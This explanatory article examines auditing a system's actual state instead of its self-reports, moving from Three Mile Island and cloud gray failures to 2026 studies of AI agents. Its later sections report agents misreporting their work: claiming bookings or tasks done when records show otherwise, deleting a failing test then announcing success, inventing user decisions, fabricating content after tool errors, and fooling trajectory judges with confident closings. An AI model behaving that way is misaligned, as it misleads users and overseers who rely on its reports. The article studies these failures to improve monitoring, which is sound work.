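# Independent auditing agents that read a system's state instead of trusting its own reports

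## What it means to audit state and not reports

An independent auditing agent is a process that judges another system's condition by inspecting its state, meaning what the system actually holds. State includes database records, files, running programs, settings and, in a neural network, the activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes an input). People more commonly rely on self-reports, which are any accounts of a system's condition that the system itself produces, such as a chart of its error rate or an AI agent's message that a job is finished. Self-reports are easy to get and often correct, but a single fault can spoil both the work and the report on it, so that a reader sees nothing wrong. Operators of power stations and cloud data centres faced this problem long before anyone deployed AI agents, and much of the reasoning about it comes from them.

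### Statement, trajectory and state

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model receives a task and picks an action. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result, and this repeats until the model marks the task as finished. Many actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, for example to look up a reservation or change a field in it.

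Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a travel-support agent whose customer wants a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines. The agent collects the booking reference, checks the reservation and replies that it has added the request. The conversation looks like a success, but the `special_requests` field in the booking record is still empty, and the customer finds out at check-in. A case like this, where the agent declares a task complete but the state shows that it is not, is called a false success. ThinkingBox, Microsoft's test environment for catching such cases, compares the records an agent leaves behind with the records that should be there.

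Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes a transcript from an outcome. A flight-booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. There are three places to look for evidence about the booking: the agent's closing statement, the trajectory (the full record of the run's messages, tool calls and responses), and the reservation itself.

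The trajectory is better evidence than the statement because its tool responses come from the booking software, not from the model. If the agent never called the tool that edits bookings, a careful reader of the trajectory can notice that the call is missing. But if the agent did call it, and the tool returned a success message and then failed to save the change, the trajectory would show no error even though the field was still empty. An auditor could find that failure only by checking the record.

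A system's state does not record everything an auditor needs to check. In the quiet-room task, the agent must also warn the customer that the hotel cannot guarantee the room. No database field holds that warning, so Microsoft has a language model check the reply for that one point. The state also does not show the steps that produced it, so Microsoft's engineers go back to the trajectory to work out why a run failed.

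An audit process obtains part of the system's state, compares it with an expectation and returns a verdict. The verdict may be an abstention, meaning the available evidence does not settle the question. The auditor is independent if it does not rely on the components, data or permissions whose failure it is supposed to detect, though this is harder to arrange than it sounds.

### The valve at Three Mile Island

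On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the circuit that cools the reactor, and a relief valve opened to let it out. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, it stuck open while control room instruments indicated that it was closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. The reactor core partially melted. It was the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power history, though the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects.

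The indicator tracked the electrical command to the valve, not the valve's position. Once the control system had sent the signal to close, the panel showed a closed valve, whether or not the valve had closed. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023), a summary for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, concludes that a command to close is not an adequate proxy for position. As with the quiet-room booking, the panel presented evidence of an instruction as evidence of a result.

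According to the chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), the valve opened three to six seconds into the accident and should have closed by about the fifteenth second. Operators did not isolate it until roughly 2.3 hours into the accident, by which time the core had already begun to heat up.

A second proxy failed in the same hours. The reactor vessel had no water-level gauge because it was always full in normal operation. Staff inferred its level from the pressurizer, a separate tank that regulates pressure, and that reading went off the top of the scale while the cooling circuit was losing water. So they switched off one emergency cooling pump after about four and a half minutes and another after ten and a half. Contrary evidence appeared at fifteen minutes, when the valve's continuing discharge burst a safety disk on the tank that collected it. These facts are much easier to connect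 in hindsight than they were with alarms ringing.

A truthful valve light would have helped, but it would have been one of many lights in the control room, and one bad indicator may not explain the whole accident. For *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, a study for an NRC inquiry, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) rebuilt the control panels at full scale from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through the first 150 minutes. They attributed the human errors to equipment design, the presentation of information, emergency procedures and training, and not to deficiencies in the operators. They found that a short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels.

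The remedies were to measure state better and to check readings against each other. The NRC called for control rooms to show the position of relief and safety valves. The bulletin had already told plants of the same make that operators should check the pressurizer level against pressure and other readings instead of relying on it alone.

### Gray failure

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) gives a general account of this pattern, drawing on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It models a system as having an observer, which gathers information about whether the system is failing, and a reactor, which uses that information to start repairs. The applications that use the system are outside it and assess its health separately, from signs such as slow responses and failed reads. A gray failure occurs when the system looks unhealthy to at least one application but healthy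 to the observer. The underlying property is differential observability, which means that the application and the observer detect different things. Because the reactor acts only on the observer's information, users suffer and no repair begins.

The simplest case is a heartbeat, a small message that a program sends at intervals to show that it is running. If the part of the program that answers requests is stuck but the part that sends heartbeats still works, a detector that relies on heartbeats registers the program as healthy even though no client gets a response.

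Huang and colleagues describe a subtler version from production. Some customers' virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical host) lost most of their network connectivity, for instance because of a driver bug. The manager responsible for detecting failures ran on another machine, but it kept receiving heartbeats because a helper program on the physical host collected them over a local channel and forwarded them, bypassing the broken network path. The failure went undetected until a user complained. Running the manager on a separate machine was not enough to catch the fault, because the manager did not read the performance counters inside the virtual machines, which had dropped soon after the fault began.

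A fault that detectors miss can still affect almost every request. Suppose a data centre has *n* core switches, and a request sends out *m* messages that each pass through one of them at random. The probability that the request touches a particular switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*, which is 99.7 per cent with four switches and twenty messages. If one switch silently drops some packets, neighbouring switches still treat it as working and do not route around it, so nearly every request is exposed to delay. Gray failures also tend to grow. A memory leak starts out harmless, then slows the applications while the observer still reports the system as healthy, and finally brings the system down. The observer detects the failure only at that last stage, when a warning is least useful.

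The machines that train AI models can also report a connection as working after it has lost most of its speed. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026), which argues for a different kind of network link, describes the connection between a graphics processor and its host computer. If signal tuning overruns its time limit, the connection can fall from 32 billion to 2.5 billion transfers a second without raising an error, and its status is still "up". Detecting the loss requires regularly reading the link's status registers.

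Borrill also defines a wrong picture of a network. Let *G*<sub>K</sub>(*t*) be the network as its components represent it at time *t*, and *G*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) the network as it is. A "ghost" exists whenever the two differ. If a connection changes at *t*₀ and an observer updates its picture at *t*₁, the observer acts on a false picture for *t*₁ − *t*₀. The same delay affects auditors, so one that reads state once an hour can leave a fault undetected for most of an hour.

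The gap is worse with language models. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of a personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs, extends differential observability to agents. In an ordinary gray failure, the detector receives no signal. A language model that receives an error message in its input may instead turn it into fluent, false output, which the user then reads as routine news. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible".

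### Dashboards and external audits

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on how its engineers keep services running, distinguishes white-box from black-box monitoring. White-box monitoring uses logs and metrics (numbers measured repeatedly over time, such as requests per second) that the system's internals expose. Black-box monitoring tests the system's behaviour from outside, as a user would experience it. An audit of state examines the system's internals, as white-box monitoring does, but gathers its own evidence, as black-box monitoring does.

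| | Dashboard of internal metrics | External audit of state |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the data | The monitored system, through its own counters and logs | The auditor, by querying records, files or processes |
| What is measured | Rates and totals: traffic, errors, response times | Whether particular parts of the state match what should be there |
| What a fault does to the reading | May distort it, freeze it or leave it looking normal | Appears as a mismatch, provided the auditor reads the affected part and does not share the fault |
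| Cost | Low per reading once built | Higher: needs access, an expected state and work for each check |
| Speed | Continuous, often within seconds | After a run or at intervals; fast for a fixed check, slower for a language model or a person |

The columns overlap somewhat. A dashboard that displays the results of outside probes is partly an audit, and an auditor with full database access can still end up reading a self-report. For example, the `special_requests` field contains what the customer cares about, but a "request completed" column that the agent filled in is still the agent's own report.

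Error rates show the limits of the dashboard column. A web server attaches a code to each response, and 200 means success. Google counts a 200 response with the wrong content as an error, but a monitor that tallies codes will record it as a success. Only a test that goes through the whole system and checks the returned content can detect the error.

Dashboards remain the right tool for many tasks. They show how fast a database is growing, whether a service has slowed since last week, and that a disk will fill in four hours. They can also reveal failures that automatic retries hide from users. To find out why web pages are slow, Google's engineers want the database's speed as measured by both the web server and the database itself, because the difference separates a slow database from a slow network. When an audit finds an empty booking field, someone still has to find out which component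 lost the request. Huang and colleagues also warn that overly active probing can burden a system that is already degraded.

### How to score an auditor

An auditor can miss a false claim or wrongly flag a true one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an auditor examines 1,000 agent runs that all ended in a claim of success, and 100 of the claims are false.

| | Auditor raises an alarm | Auditor passes the run |
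|---|---|---|
| **False success** (100) | 80 caught | 20 missed |
| **Real success** (900) | 40 false alarms | 860 correctly passed |

Recall is the share of real faults that the auditor catches, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 80 of 120, or 67 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that trigger an alarm, here 40 of 900, or 4.4 per cent. A gray failure belongs in the "missed" cell if we treat the application's experience as the truth and the observer as the detector.

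Precision depends heavily on how common faults are. If the same auditor checks 1,000 runs with only ten false successes, it catches eight and raises about 44 false alarms, so its precision falls to 15 per cent. People stop reading alarms when most of them are false. Google recounts that its Bigtable storage service once produced so many alerts that the team often missed the problems that affected users.

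Many auditors produce a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, so someone must choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. The curve of recall against false-alarm rate over all thresholds is the receiver operating characteristic, and the area under it, AUROC, summarises the auditor's performance in one number. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty run scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how common faults are, so when faults are rare, most alarms from an auditor with an excellent AUROC can still be false.

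Abstentions complicate all of these figures. If an auditor faces 100 false successes, catches 60, passes 15 and abstains on 25, its recall is 80 per cent over the runs it decided and 60 per cent over all 100. Both figures are correct, so a published recall means little unless the reader knows which one it is.

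## How internal metrics stay green while a system fails

Wu's personal assistant, which links language models to WhatsApp and Discord, provides an unusually detailed record of silent failure. It has run on a single Mac since March 2026, and about 40 scheduled jobs gather material, file notes and send the user daily digests. By June the system had 827 checks on its code and configuration and 4,286 unit tests, which are short programs that check whether one piece of code gives the expected result on sample input. Still, 22 incidents got past them between 9 April and 2 June. Each lasted between 13 hours and 60 days while the system's indicators stayed mostly green. A person reading the output discovered about 70 per cent of the incidents, often because a digest looked shallow or never arrived.

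These numbers come from one system with one operator, who may read output more attentively than most. Wu and an AI collaborator, Anthropic's Claude, built the system, wrote up the incidents and classified them, and nobody independent checked the labels. They included only failures that the tests had missed, so the tests' detection rate of about zero is weak evidence about the value of tests in general. The counts also omit any failure still undiscovered in June. The mechanisms are better supported than the counts, because Wu traced each one through the code and several also occur in unrelated systems.

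Wu first sorted the incidents by the job or file that failed, but dropped that scheme because the same mechanism kept recurring in unrelated jobs. The five classes Wu settled on describe how a fault escapes notice.

| Class | Incidents | How the fault escapes notice |
|---|---|---|
| A. Environment quirks | 1, plus 6 smaller events | The code is correct, but the production machine behaves differently from the development machine |
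| B. Mismatched assumptions | 4 | The code relies on a file layout or input format that production does not have |
| C. Swallowed and diluted errors | 5 | A component discards an error, or passes it on without its cause |
| D. Fabrication | 4 | The system turns an error or stray text into plausible false content |
| E. Omissions and blind spots | 8 | Someone skips a deployment step, or a diagnostic tool cannot see the fault and returns a normal reading |

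### Attempts counted as results

Many status messages record only that a program tried to do something. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a follow-up on the same assistant, describes two jobs that fed material into the assistant's store of notes. Both called the note-writing program with options it did not recognise. The program threw the content away, saved a note containing only the name of the first option, printed "recorded" and returned a success code. It wrote 327 of these notes over about five months, and they passed into the search index and the nightly summaries. The operator found them only because an unrelated query returned zero for a count that should have been positive. In another case, a digest's footer gave the number of sources analysed as nineteen, although a cut-off had dropped four of them before the text reached the model.

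Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, found that a release gate, an automatic check that must pass before new software ships, was reporting passes without completing all its tests. The gate tested a set of detectors against stored sensor data. One database was not ready in the test environment, so every test that used it stopped with an error. The gate ran neither of its two false-alarm tests and only six of its eight consistency tests, yet it reported a pass after 48 seconds. Builds stayed green this way for about two weeks.

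One of the gate's rules passed a build if there were no violations among the test results. When every test crashed, there were no results and therefore no violations, so the build passed. Another rule combined the results into a single true-or-false answer and blocked the build only if the answer was false. When there were no results to combine, it produced a "no answer" marker, which is not equal to false, so the build passed there as well. Jeon's repaired gate calculates how many tests should run from the test definitions, also requires the same number of results, and treats "unable to determine" as a failure. The next build failed on the same six of eight.

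Even then, the gate did not measure how well the detectors worked. In separate work, one detector cleared its threshold by 0.000177 percentage points, which looked the same on the console as a pass by a wide margin.

Jeon also documents a bookkeeping error in vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. At every step, a cache manager added 1,500 slots to its count of free space, even though the releases it was counting had freed nothing. By the sixth step it counted 15,692 free slots in a cache that holds 8,192, and the program would have accepted an input too large for the cache. Jeon searched for cases of this general kind and gathered nine, but did not count the systems without the problem. The nine cases show that the problem exists outside Wu's assistant, but not how common it is.

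*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) summarises a study of 142,387 automated build jobs in 81 industrial projects, which looked for jobs that were marked successful without finishing their work. The most common causes were errors in handling output files, caching errors, and scripts that ignored exit codes, the numbers programs return to signal success or failure. AI workflows can fail in the same way. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, Bholani (2026) simulated a workflow with a backup for any single tool failure. When several tools failed together, it skipped steps and still finished normally in 3 of 19 scenarios, in one case refunding a customer without notifying them.

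### Errors swallowed or stripped of their cause

Programmers often write code that catches errors so that one bad item does not stop a whole run, but someone still needs to be told about those errors. Wu's system ran its checks in a daily audit and marked a check "fail" if it found a problem and "error" if the check itself crashed. The function that wrote the summary counted only "fail", so the audit reported that every rule held while a number of its checks were broken. A related defect left 67 other checks running empty code for months.

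Automation can copy a mistake quickly. A batch tool added a validation step to eight job scripts but left out the import statement it needed, so the step crashed in all eight. A guard meant to keep jobs running despite errors caught each crash and skipped the validation, and all the tests passed.

AI-written code may be especially prone to this. *AIRA* (2026), a proposed framework for inspecting such code, argues that it tends to suppress errors and keep running in a degraded state that the output does not reveal. Tests may not catch this either. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 sets of code changes from five coding agents and found that error-handling code was the most consistently under-tested part. Tests missed up to 86 per cent of it in Java and 81 per cent in Python.

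An error can also lose the information that would explain it before it reaches a person. On two consecutive days, Wu's evening digest failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which means that an intermediary received a bad response from the server behind it. A circuit breaker, which stops requests to a failing service, had cut off the assistant's main model provider. The system had fallen back on another provider, and the daytime jobs had used up that provider's free quota. The provider's reply contained the explanation, but it was lost as three components passed the error along.

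| Component | What it received | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, which connects the system to model providers | A reply explaining that the quota had run out | A 502 error with the explanation in its body |
| Proxy, which sits between the adapter and the jobs | The 502 error and its body | The short text of the error, without the body |
| Client, which made the request for the digest | The short text | "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |

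Each step is reasonable by itself, since components commonly shorten the errors they pass on. Someone who saw only the 502 would probably have looked for a network or server fault. Calling this failure silent is a stretch, because an alert did arrive. Wu counts it as silent because the alert contained nothing to act on, and concedes that others might classify two or three incidents differently.

### Tests built on the code's own mistake

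A unit test checks code against its author's assumptions about production, so if those assumptions are wrong, the test can pass indefinitely. One of Wu's components looked in three locations for the file that lists all the scheduled jobs, but the deployment process had put it in a fourth. The component then switched to a fallback mode that did no filtering and logged the switch, but nobody read that log line for five days. A companion feature that should have published health scores never ran. The tests kept passing because their sample folders followed the same mistaken layout.

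Another set of twelve tests passed on text with a heading format that the real calling program never produced. In production, the code sent three message windows instead of four. In the clearest example, from Wu's follow-up, a critical alert was supposed to fire when no language model was available. It searched a program's output for a particular phrase, but the program had never written that phrase. The alert's unit test passed because the test supplied the phrase itself.

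Class A faults come from a similar gap between two machines. Wu and Claude developed the code on Linux, but it ran on a Mac, whose versions of common tools are stricter. On the Mac, a text-processing tool quit when it met an invalid character, which stopped a monitoring script. Nothing monitored that script, so it stayed down for seven days. The Mac's older version of the command shell also disabled the alarm that another monitoring script was supposed to raise about its own errors.

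### Jobs that never ran and alarms that never sounded

A job that never starts produces no errors and leaves no log to scan. Wu's system gained a new daily analysis that was written, tested, registered and deployed. The last step, adding a line to the crontab (the table the operating system uses to start scheduled jobs), depended on someone remembering it, and nobody did. Two tools should have detected the missing line but didn't. A pre-deployment checker searched for only one of the two warnings that a missing job could produce. The tool that installed crontab lines ignored the exit code of its own installation and compared line counts too loosely, so it could display a green tick for an installation that the system had rejected. Wu later built an engine that compares the declared list of jobs with the real crontab. Even so, the follow-up reports a weekly upgrade monitor that had no crontab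 entry for four months and existed only in documents.

Alarms can also be absent while a system fails. The gateway that carries the assistant's messages once went down for nine hours despite three separate alarms. A quiet-hours filter suppressed both notification channels, including the one reserved for emergencies. A second program detected the outage and logged a warning but sent no alert. The restart script reported success without checking whether the gateway was healthy.

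The shortest silence in the study lasted 13 hours. It happened because the agent, after finishing a task, saved some "task complete" notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The filename was ordinary as far as the task went, but the surrounding software reserved that file for control instructions. If the file contained any text, the software instructed the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needed attention, and the gateway removes that acknowledgement from outgoing messages. The user therefore got an empty reply to every message, even though the model, the gateway and the control file all worked as designed.

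### Fabrication from an error

In the four Class D (fail-plausible) incidents, the failure reached the user as content. The worst began with a nightly job that collects interesting signals from about 290 notes. A language model extracts the signals in batches, and a later call combines the extracts into an analysis.

1. A piece of text scraped from the web contained a malformed character, half of a two-part code that is invalid on its own.
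2. The program that was writing the request in JSON, a standard text format for data, hit the character and stopped midway, which left the request cut short.
3. The adapter rejected the request with error 400, meaning a bad request.
4. The extraction step printed its error messages to standard output, the same channel that carried its results. The calling script saved everything on that channel, and the store of extracts filled with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
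5. The combining call asked the model to find themes across the extracts. The model produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models.
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Wu says that every component behaved as designed, though the logging function in step 4 arguably did not. The most important repair, only a few characters long, redirected diagnostic messages to standard error, a separate channel meant for them, so that no later error could enter the store by that route.

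Two of the other cases also involved a model that received text out of place. In one, the system had saved a technical alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question thirty-six minutes later, the model replied with invented instructions to change the Mac's security permissions. In the other, the model saw a list of research papers and announced the public release of a version number that existed only in the project's internal change log. In the remaining case, a weekly review's model call failed, a fallback script filled the review with leftover headings, and the job's status file wrongly recorded that a model had written it.

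Controlled experiments suggest why this happens. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, questions it could answer only by calling a tool, and made every call return something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value the tool had not supplied or blamed a made-up restriction. On the main set of 688 questions, with a prompt typical of deployed systems, 14.1 per cent of answers were dishonest. No answers were dishonest when the tool's response carried an error status, but 45.3 per cent were when the status was "ok" and the value was blacked out. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded cut the overall rate to 0.87 per cent.

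The platform crisis fits the "ok" condition quite well. The model received the words "HTTP Error 400" in the place reserved for extracts, and nothing marked the call as failed.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four models on longer tasks with real files and databases, planning a tool fault in each of 2,100 runs. When tools returned only part of the data, agents gave a confident wrong answer in 38.3 per cent of runs, compared with 13 to 15 per cent when a call was refused outright, such as for lack of permission. One agent summed half of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts bad data when it first arrives and builds on it. In 91 per cent of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at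 most once.

Clear errors produced no dishonest answers in the first experiment but a fair number of fabrications in the second. The tasks may explain the difference. Sethi's questions had one tool and no other source for the answer, while Kaynar's agents could carry on and look elsewhere, which gave them more chances to go wrong. A better model helps only in part. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest overall fabrication rate of the four models in Kaynar's experiment, at 5.5 per cent of runs, but it fabricated in 27.2 per cent of runs with partial data.

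### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Nearly all of Wu's incidents had three layers of cause. The trigger is the event that starts the failure, such as a malformed character or a line that a model leaves out. The amplifier is the design flaw that lets the failure spread. The concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing the failure, such as a status file that always contains "ok" or a filter that suppresses alarms at night. In the platform crisis, the malformed character was the trigger and the shared output channel was the amplifier. The concealer was arguably the digest, which looked like any other digest.

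The failure of Jeon's release gate fits much the same pattern, though Jeon does not use these terms. An unprepared database set off the failure. A setup script downgraded the resulting error to a warning and continued, and the gate then dropped the crashed tests before it counted violations. That last step is hard to label because it both spread the fault into the verdict and hid it. The labels are also easier to assign once the outcome is known. They are more useful for guiding repairs than for explaining causes.

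It is generally better to fix the amplifier and the concealer than the trigger, because malformed characters will keep appearing, while errors can mix with data in only a limited number of places, all under the builders' control. Wu reports that whenever a fault recurred, the earlier fix had addressed only its trigger. For example, Wu had repaired the missing import statement in one script two days before the batch tool copied the same omission into eight.

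Later, the same system's nightly analysis drew nearly all its citations from a single month, because it read a fixed-size window at one end of a growing archive. According to Wu's follow-up, the first repair moved the window to the other end and passed all 22 of its tests, but it only shifted the bias to a different month. A person noticed this by reading the result, and the second repair chose notes by their content.

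How long each fault went unnoticed depended more on where it was than on how complicated the code was. Ordinary coding errors tended to show up at the next test or run. The faults that lasted for weeks were in deployment steps, operating-system permissions and the monitoring of the monitors themselves, where no test ran. In the 60-day case, the Mac's security system had been blocking a backup, and it had also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate.

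## How often AI agents' accounts of their work are wrong

Wu's incidents all come from one assistant. In 2026 several research teams measured misreporting across many agents and tasks. Their headline figures range from about 2 per cent to 80 per cent, largely because the teams differed in what they counted as wrong and which runs they left out of the total.

### False claims, unsupported claims and omissions

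An agent's report can contain false claims, which contradict the evidence, and unsupported claims, which go beyond it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes examples of both. One agent added four to-do files to an existing six and falsely reported that the total had risen to fourteen. Another ran a code checker, kept only the output line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." That claim was unsupported because the line shows only that the check ran, and it can also appear when the checker has found errors.

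An agent's report can omit something the reader needs. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent repairing Django, a framework for building websites. The agent worked out that, on some sites, changing a password could cause a server error when the user next connected from another device, but its progress reports did not explain this.

None of these errors requires intent to deceive. The to-do count looks like bad arithmetic, and a fail-plausible model can pass on false content without any sign of error. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) count a report as an overclaim if the agent's own transcript contradicts it, regardless of the agent's intent.

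Some transcripts show that the agent had the right information. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, quotes an agent that removed a failing test, noted the removal in its reasoning, and then told the user "Integration Tests Converted". This is evidence that the agent had registered the removal, but not evidence of a motive. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may reward reports that look successful, because graders often cannot tell finished work from a convincing account of it.

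### Reports from everyday coding work

SWE-chat is a public collection of conversations between coding agents and software developers who agreed to have their sessions logged. Two teams measured misreporting in it and got 37 per cent and 2 per cent.

Yang and colleagues reported the higher figure. They sampled 500 sessions, took one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 that described work on a specific task. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another author verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2 per cent), and two or more in 100 of those.

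This standard is strict, since one wrong detail is enough to fail a long and otherwise accurate report. But the accuracy scores that Yang and colleagues give for their detector imply that unfaithful claims were also fairly common, at about a fifth of the claims they could settle.

Zhang found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. A language model, Claude Opus 5, read each session and judged whether the agent had oversold its work, meaning that a reasonable user would come away with a better picture of the work than the evidence supported. The figure counts only cases where the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as untested code reaching production.

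Transluce's instructions to the judge use two examples to distinguish severe cases from milder ones. In the severe one, an agent asked the user sixteen questions through a broken tool, received an empty answer each time, invented the user's choices and saved them as settled product decisions. In the milder one, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. Yang's definition would probably cover both, so the two results are compatible. Unfaithful claims are common in these sessions, but severe ones are rare.

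Zhang's summary gives a severe overselling rate of around 2 per cent and a total of 8,600 sessions, but the rate does not apply to all of those sessions. The total includes 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own coding work, where the rate was 0.1 per cent. The rate across both collections is about 1 per cent. The gap between the collections has no clear explanation, because the developers, models and tasks all differed.

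To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were false after a user challenged them.

| Kind of error | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Reporting "Done" after sending the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The to-do count of fourteen |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | Naming one audio component as the cause of silence without isolating it |
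| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Calling a new fix "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the old version |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because some claims fit two categories. The sample favours errors that users noticed, so it is a poor guide to how common each kind of error is overall.

Many of these reports described real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and completed its upload, but the pull request (the proposal through which the project would accept the changes) was tracking a different copy of the code. The tests could not have revealed this, but anyone who opened the pull request could have seen that it was unchanged. Fixing such problems took a median of three more messages from the user.

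### False success in customer service

In customer-service tests, a program can compare the agent's claim with the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs from the public results of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated airline, retail or telecom customer. The runs came from eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A run passes only if the final state matches the task's specification, and 1,730 runs failed.

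Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for set phrases. Words such as "successfully" or "has been" marked a claim of completion, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human marked an honest failure. Messages with both or neither were ambiguous. This produced 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. The rule is crude and could label a message a false success when it truthfully reports one completed action in a run that failed for another reason. Still, a person who checked 100 of the false-success labels agreed with 92.

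False success made up 45 per cent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 per cent in retail, but 3 per cent in telecom. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can check the state independently, and Advani suggests this discourages false claims. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one domain with 15 false successes, and telecom troubleshooting differs from refunds and bookings in other ways.

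The rate of false success claims varied more between models than between the airline and retail domains. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13 per cent of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview did so in 79 per cent. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in the false successes that reasoning tended to consist of arguments that the action should have worked, with no check of whether it had.

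Advani found an even higher rate, 75.8 per cent of failures, in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. The models there are old (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. It also covers only two agent designs, because the other two reported success whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. It is mainly useful as a check on the phrase search. AppWorld agents record success or failure in a database field, so the labels do not depend on wording, and false success was common there too.

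### Why trajectory judges believe confident closings

Many operators monitor agents with a trajectory judge, a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether it succeeded. Advani tested five judges on about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. Some prompts gave the judge a checklist or told it to go through the run step by step, and others left out the agent's closing message or all of its prose.

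The highest AUROC of any combination was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed. Guessing would score 0.5. Giving the judges the benchmark's own task specification, including the list of expected actions, did not help.

Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident language as evidence of completion. Three findings support it.

- On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs with completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion than runs with admissions of failure, regardless of the actual outcome.
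- When every run in the comparison had failed, the judges consistently rated the honest failures as worse than the false successes.
- When Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closings of honest failures in a confident style and left the tool calls alone, two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

The closing message explains only part of the judges' errors. Removing it raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to only 0.640 and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. The rewriting test left about three-quarters of verdicts unchanged. The judges seem to have been poor at working out what had happened from the tool calls, and so to have relied on a confident closing message.

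Advani reports a similar failure on AppWorld, where there are no closing messages and the best judge scored 0.54. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge was asked whether the agent had completed its task, and every run in that test had failed. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5, since the agent claimed success in half the runs and admitted failure in the other half.

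A much simpler tool did better on tau2-bench. Advani trained text classifiers that weigh only the words and word pairs in a run, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside their training data. They had the advantage of learning from labelled examples. A classifier that was not given the closing message did almost as well, which suggests that the classifiers had not merely relearned the phrases used to assign the labels. They do depend on the vocabulary of each domain. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored below 0.7.

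If an operator sends the most suspicious tenth of runs to a person, the better classifier catches 72 per cent of false successes, and half of its alarms are correct. Advani compares this with 13 per cent for the best judge, which exaggerates the difference because nearly half of the runs in the judge's test set were false successes. Even a perfect judge could have caught only about a fifth of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. In the classifier's data, about 7 per cent of runs were false successes. AUROC does not depend on this proportion, so it gives a fairer comparison, with 0.83 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge.

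All five judges were also older models, and newer ones may do better. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model. FaithDetector splits a report into claims, compares each one with the preceding records, and returns a verdict with supporting evidence.

| Method, both using GPT-6 Astra | Precision on unfaithful claims | Recall on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.9% | 87.0% |
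| A plain request to find unfaithful claims | 78.8% | 59.7% |

The detailed instructions clearly helped, since both rows used the same model and records. But this does not overturn Advani's result, because FaithDetector's task was different and probably easier. Yang's annotators based their labels on the same records that the detector read, and the scoring excluded claims those records could not settle, whereas Advani's labels came from the final state of the database.

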